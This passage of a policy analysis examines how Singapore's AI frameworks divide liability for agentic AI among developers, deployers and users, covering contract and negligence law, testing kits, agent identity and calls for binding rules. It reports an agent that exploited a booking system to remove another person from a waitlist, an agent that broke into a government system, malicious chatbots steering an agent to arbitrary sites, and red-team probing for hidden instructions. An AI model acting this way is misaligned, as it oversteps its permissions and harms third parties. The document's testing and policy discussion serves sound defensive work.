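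This is good practical advice, but it is hard for many users to follow. Routing the agent's traffic through a filter and supplying its passwords from a secure vault takes a specialist, while much of OpenClaw's appeal is that non-specialists can easily start using it. Safer variants exist, but the *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) leaves organisations to verify whether these meet their needs. OpenClaw's developers could change a default once for everyone, and have released many security fixes, but the case study gives them no recommendations. Individuals are in much the same position as firms. *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Singapore agencies warned people in November 2026 that they remain responsible for how they use personal agents and may be liable for what the agents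 do.

### The two frameworks compared

The 2024 framework proposes assigning duties according to what each party can control and asks model developers to lead in working out the details. IMDA's agentic framework makes no similar request and does not mention the cloud industry's shared responsibility models. The June update did not change this.

| Party | 2024 framework | Agentic framework, version 1.5 |
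|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Leads the division of responsibility; trains for safety, discloses facts about the model, handles reports of flaws | Has a place in the value chain but no list of duties |
| Cloud or platform provider | Cloud provider shares responsibility, with few specific duties | Platform provider has a place in the chain but no list of duties |
| Tooling provider | No separate role | Has a place in the chain; the deployer decides which tools to trust |
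| System provider | Part of "application deployer" | Separate role; shares the general advice on design and testing if it also deploys the agent |
| Deployer | Part of "application deployer"; assesses its own use and adds safeguards | Remains accountable; limits the agent, supervises it, manages suppliers and informs users |
| End user | Follows the terms of use | Uses the agent responsibly, with information and training from the deployer |

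The 2024 framework expected developers to take the lead, whereas the 2026 framework gives deployers nearly all the duties. MDDI launched the agentic framework as a guide "for enterprises to deploy Agentic AI responsibly", so it naturally covers what deployers can do. Nothing in it withdraws the 2024 framework's recommendations for developers, so the difference need not mean that the burden has shifted from developers to their customers.

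The government has been somewhat inconsistent about who the framework is for. In August 2026 a member of Parliament asked what standard of care applies to deployers of autonomous agents. MDDI (2026) replied that the framework contained "guidance for developers of agentic AI systems", then described the duties of deploying organisations without naming a standard. "Developers" here probably means firms that build agents rather than firms that train models. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, likewise describes the framework as guidance for both developers and deployers.

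On balance, the difference in audience explains the text better than a change of policy. IMDA evidently still thinks developers have responsibilities. In the discussion paper it issued alongside version 1.5, it writes that model developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's capabilities and safety properties, and it considers giving different responsibilities to different parts of the chain. The practical effect may still resemble a policy shift, because deployers now have about 50 pages on their duties regarding agents, while model developers have only the general chapters of 2024, written before most of these products existed.

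### Can a deployer carry these duties?

The framework has good reason to put the deployer first. The retailer decides whether an agent should handle refunds, how much it may pay out and which records it can open, and no model developer could make those choices for it. A clear rule also helps the shopper, who needs one firm to approach. Fintech News Singapore's *Who's to blame when AI goes wrong?* praises the framework for removing ambiguity about who is accountable. The framework does make clear who is responsible first, but it does not settle what the deployer can then recover from its suppliers.

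Companies can adopt some protections without bargaining with vendors. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, uses software with built-in agents from many vendors. By default, it confines each agent to its vendor's own system, because the vendor may not have tested how the agent behaves across several systems. A small retailer could apply the same principle by not giving a vendor's agent access to the retailer's customer file.

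But such limits cannot correct a fault in the model. Suppose it tends to doubt complaints from people who write poor English. A $100 cap would restrict the size of each wrong decision but would not make the decisions fair, and a shop with a few dozen refunds a month might never notice the pattern. The developer can test the model on thousands of cases, so it is much more likely to find the fault. *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) quotes Singapore minister Josephine Teo as calling the risks "honestly not completely well understood". This uncertainty makes it difficult for a small firm to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

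Contracts are another weak point. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), a law firm's briefing that is not specific to Singapore, finds that standard indemnities do not usually cover an agent's actions, so a customer facing claims over its agent's mistakes may have no clear way to recover the cost. The briefing adds that suppliers typically provide the software "as is" unless the customer negotiates hard. Suppliers may have little room to offer better terms. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that developers of the most advanced models often disclaim liability for the accuracy of their outputs, and that suppliers may pass these terms on to their own customers.

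IMDA's advice to clarify obligations in the contract therefore helps a bank more than a shop. A bank might obtain a warranty of accuracy, a partial indemnity and notice of known problems. According to the trade publication Reworked, large financial institutions have the purchasing power to demand all three, but most do not use it. A shop can accept the supplier's standard terms, narrow its use of the agent or do without it. If the terms fall short, IMDA would have the shop narrow its use or do without the agent, which is prudent but leaves the terms unchanged.

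IMDA's discussion paper asks how parties with little bargaining power could be better equipped and, according to Hogan Lovells' *IMDA discussion paper explores legal responsibility for AI agents*, calls for further study of measures to protect them. It is more definite about how to divide responsibilities along the value chain, suggesting that developers deal with baseline risks and deployers add safeguards for their particular use, with standardised disclosures to make this division workable. For a small deployer, these disclosures would improve on the current advice to request information from each supplier, because a developer would publish the facts once for all its customers and the deployer could read them without negotiating. The deployer would still need someone able to interpret them, and disclosure alone would not oblige the developer to fix the faults it described.

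## Law, testing and agent identity behind the voluntary duties

Although both frameworks are voluntary, a retailer may still have to pay for what its agent does. A shopper who sues would rely on general law, most of it older than AI. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community on how well that law fits agents. Most of them thought that courts could handle many cases through contract and negligence, with some adaptation. They were less confident that an injured person could prove her case in practice.

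### Claims against the retailer and its suppliers

The simplest claim is in contract. If the retailer's terms promise a refund for damaged shoes and its agent refuses one, the shopper can claim the money without finding out why the agent erred. But ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the shopper cannot sue on any promise the software house made to the retailer that the agent is accurate.

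The shopper can also sue firms further up the chain for negligence, but she would have to prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than it should have, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of loss. IMDA's group generally agreed that a firm takes too little care if it lacks adequate safeguards in the area it controls, which is close to the 2024 framework's control rule. The group disagreed about whether model developers should guard only against baseline risks, since they cannot anticipate every use, or do more because they control the base model.

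Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and the exact way it came about does not matter. This weakens a firm's defence that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. In one of IMDA's examples, a trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed it may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might lose people money. Similarly, the retailer can foresee wrong refunds without foreseeing the reasoning that leads to them. If the type of harm is entirely new, however, it could still be that nobody is liable.

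Proving fault is a bigger obstacle. To show which firm was responsible, the shopper might need the agent's logs, the software house's code and details of the model's training, all held by others who may treat some of them as trade secrets. Some members of the group thought it nearly impossible to pinpoint a fault in a trained model, while others answered that courts already cope with difficult evidence. That may be true in a large commercial dispute, but a shopper is unlikely to hire experts to recover the price of a pair of shoes.

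### Quoine v B2C2 and the knowledge of a machine

Singapore's courts have already dealt with a contract that two computers made by mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside market prices. As a result, a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The argument for reversing the trades was unilateral mistake, which applies when one party makes a mistake and the other knows of it. Since no human had agreed to the trades, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

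In the 2020 decision, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He did not know of any mistake, so the trades were binding. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious error.

If the retailer's agent offers a shopper $10,000 for a $100 pair of shoes, a court can ask what she knew. *Quoine* becomes more relevant if she sends her own agent to negotiate. However, the programs in that case were deterministic, meaning they followed fixed rules, and IMDA considers it an open question whether the same reasoning applies to AI agents. An agent can make a deal its programmer never contemplated. The majority's approach might then let the firm controlling the agent disclaim liability because the agent behaved unexpectedly. The minority's approach seems to suit agents better, but it makes contracts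 less certain, since the outcome depends on what a court later finds commercially reasonable.

### Consumer and data protection

The retailer might post a notice that its agent can make mistakes. IMDA points to two statutes that limit such disclaimers in certain cases, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act 2003. The Fair Trading Act also lets consumers sue over misleading statements, which could include a false claim that they have 60 days to return shoes. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline in 2024 to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about a discount. A Singapore court would not have to follow that decision, but the facts are close to the retailer's.

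Data protection law offers a more direct route when an address is leaked. The Personal Data Protection Act requires an organisation to make reasonable security arrangements for personal data it holds or controls, including data that another firm processes on its behalf. The retailer therefore cannot avoid the duty by blaming its software house, though the software house may owe security duties too. The act also applies to a model developer that handles shoppers' data for the retailer, but it does not make the developer liable for the model's general quality. PDPC can fine an organisation up to S$1 million, or up to 10% of Singapore turnover for a large organisation. Individuals can sue for loss, and in *Reed v Bellingham* (2022) the Court of Appeal accepted that this includes emotional distress.

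A firm can face these duties without deploying an agent. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports that an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers.

### What became of the 2024 proposals for redress

The 2024 framework cited two draft EU directives as examples of how to make claims easier. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw one of them, the AI Liability Directive, because it expected no agreement on it. The other, the revised Product Liability Directive, became law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. IMDA notes that it covers AI systems placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. But its recitals exclude privacy infringements and purely financial losses,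 so even in Europe the directive alone would not compensate someone for a leaked address or a wrong refund.

Unlike the EU's, Singapore's product liability rules apply only in narrow settings, such as consumer goods that fail safety standards, and do not cover losses from AI. IMDA's group cautioned against broader rules without further study, but considered how strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, might work for agents. In one version, a designated firm compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whichever firms were at fault. This would suit the shopper because she would be paid before the firms argued over who was at fault. The group worried that liability might have no clear limit and that firms might take less care if someone else pays.

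IMDA also lists legal presumptions and simpler dispute procedures as options for further study. Presuming fault when a firm cannot produce its logs would address the problem of proof more narrowly than strict liability, and would give firms a reason to keep good records. The paper does not cover insurance, including the 2024 framework's idea of no-fault insurance.

In May 2026, Cai Yinzhou, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government was considering strict liability. MDDI (2026) replied that courts could apply existing tort and contract law, and that it would keep studying whether there were gaps.

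### Testing as evidence of care

A firm facing a negligence claim will want to show that it took reasonable precautions. Test records can help, particularly while nobody has settled what safeguards are reasonable for an agent. They can also weaken its defence if a test revealed the fault and the firm released the agent anyway.

On 14 October 2026 IMDA launched a guide to such testing, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps:

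1. Identify the risks.
2. Design tests for them.
3. Analyse the test results and the agent's logs.
4. Monitor the agent continuously and retest it.

The logs matter because an agent can complete its task by improper means. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent booking a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only the agent's final answer could have missed this. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit therefore also covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, the decisions it makes and whether it stays within its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

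A small retailer may not be able to run such tests itself. The AI Verify Foundation now accredits outside testers, starting with AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The Foundation evaluates each firm's technical competence, operations and finances. Accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific kinds of testing, AsiaOne reports. The accreditation applies to the tester, so a retailer that hires an accredited firm cannot present its agent as approved by the government.

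#### Knovel's test of data boundaries

Knovel tested an internal system that staff at City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, use to look up business information. CDL wanted to know whether the system would show people data they had no right to see. Knovel used seven user accounts and four business domains, giving 28 combinations to check. Its testers logged into restricted accounts and approached forbidden topics gradually over several messages. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.

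The testers also tried to exploit the system's helpfulness by giving it partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them or fill in the gaps. IMDA's agentic framework describes this method but does not include the results. Other firms could copy the method, and the software house could use it to check whether one shopper can obtain another's address.

#### The Google and government sandbox

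Google, CSA, GovTech (the government's technology agency) and IMDA tested a different kind of agent, one that operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. They tried using it to check government websites, test other companies' chatbots and help people apply for social assistance.

In the social assistance tests, the agent had to leave out personal details that were irrelevant to the application. IMDA reports that the agent included them in "a significant number of cases". Its displayed reasoning suggested that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received. In the chatbot tests, some malicious chatbots got the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. The agent also relied on screenshots and had trouble copying long answers accurately.

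The table applies the control rule to both tests.

| Fault | Who could fix it |
|---|---|
| A user obtains data from a forbidden domain (the risk Knovel tested) | System provider, by checking the user's permissions before the agent retrieves anything; deployer, by keeping those permissions correct |
| The system completes its hidden instructions for a user (the risk Knovel tested) | System provider, by keeping secrets out of the instructions; model developer, by training the model to resist such requests |
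| The agent submits needless personal details | Deployer, by giving it less data; system provider, by having the user review the form; model developer, through training |
| The agent obeys a malicious chatbot | System provider or deployer, by allowing only approved websites; model developer, by making the model more resistant |
| The agent miscopies long answers | System provider, by giving it the text directly; model developer, by improving how it reads screens |

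To reduce the needless details, IMDA suggests giving the agent more specific instructions. That is a reasonable first step, but withholding irrelevant documents would be more reliable when the deployer knows in advance what an application needs.

### Tracing an agent to a responsible party

A legal claim is of little use if nobody knows whose agent caused the loss. If an unknown agent orders 40 pairs of shoes from the retailer and the buyer later denies sending it, the retailer needs a way to trace the agent. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should also record whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. Current login systems make this difficult because they are usually designed for one person with fixed permissions, while an agent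 may work for several people or create further agents.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, has linked identity to authority in its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may open and how much it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and keeps a tamper-proof log. After a wrong payment, investigators could see whether the director had set the limit too high or the agent had made an error within that limit.

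Several Singapore agencies are working on identity for agents, as AsiaOne reported in November 2026:

- The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, is developing Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime with banks and AI firms. The system would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through, and keep records for auditors.
- IMDA is exploring with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of website names, could also identify agents.
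- GovTech is building an internal registry of the agents that government agencies deploy and the officers responsible for them.

A domain name could help the retailer find the organisation behind an agent, but would not by itself show that the organisation had authorised an order for 40 pairs of shoes. The MAS system would check that authority, but only for financial transactions.

On 4 November, Tin Pei Ling, a member of Parliament, proposed a national registry that would let different parties verify both an agent's identity and its mandate, without separate "walled gardens" for each platform. Jasmin Lau replied that the government supported these aims but would first work with industry and build on emerging standards, then assess whether a national registry was needed.

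Waiting to set up a registry is defensible while companies are still developing the technical standards, since an early registry might record information that other systems cannot use. The registry would also have to cover agents that people run on their own computers or send from abroad. If registration were voluntary, careless operators would be the least likely to register. Even a complete registry would only identify who answers for an agent, and the courts would still have to decide whether that party owes compensation.

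### Advice for users of personal agents

The party responsible for a personal agent is often an individual. IMDA, CSA and GovTech issued an advisory for users of these agents on 6 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) summarises its five parts, which advise users to limit what the agent can access, keep control of important actions, find out how providers use their information, watch for scams and consider other people's privacy.

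The agencies advise people to keep agents out of banking, government and healthcare accounts, never to share one-time passwords, and to approve significant actions one at a time instead of choosing "always allow". They also ask users to disclose when an agent has prepared or sent a message.

The agencies warn that users may be held liable for what their agents do. This is fair when someone has ignored their advice and given an agent access to a bank account. It is harder to justify when a scammer hides instructions in an ordinary web page, because the user may never see them and the provider is better able to detect the attack.

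### Should the duties become binding?

In October 2026 members of Parliament questioned ministers about an experimental OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government system in June. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later. In a written reply on 6 October, Josephine Teo said that no Singapore agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent, and that the government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses.

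The next day, Alex Yam asked whether AI developers had to report incidents promptly to the local authorities. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said he welcomed companies taking responsibility, but that Singapore "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us". He placed the responsibility on local organisations to protect themselves and said the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting rules. In AsiaOne's account, he did not identify any existing requirement for developers to report incidents.

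Politicians from both the governing party and the opposition have pressed for binding rules, mostly by asking questions. Sylvia Lim asked about enforceable standards, and Alex Yeo asked whether the government would require human oversight of automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as decisions about jobs. The argument for such rules is that guidance mainly influences firms already willing to follow it. A job applicant cannot negotiate for human review, and a small deployer cannot make a foreign developer disclose a fault.

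Teo accepts part of this argument. In AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), she compares AI with civil aviation, where hundreds of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and says AI will need "similar set-ups" in time. But she says AI safeguards are still taking shape and need more research and testing.

MDDI has made the main case for keeping the duties voluntary for now, arguing that much existing law already applies to AI and that the need for more depends on how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether current measures work. It has promised to act when current measures are inadequate and it can design a suitable response. For example, Parliament has passed a law against digitally manipulated content of election candidates. In the meantime, MDDI writes, regulators get feedback from guidelines for particular sectors before they decide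 on future policy. MDDI has taken a similar approach to chatbots, describing IMDA's transparency guidelines for them as a "voluntary baseline".

The case for waiting to legislate is strongest for technical requirements, because a law that prescribed today's tests might soon be out of date, and firms could comply with it while missing newer risks. The case is much weaker for incident reporting, because a developer that knows its agent has broken into someone's system can tell the victim even if testing methods are still immature. A reporting duty would also give deployers information that they cannot get from their own tests or contracts. It would be harder to enforce against a developer with no presence in Singapore, but many large developers do business there.
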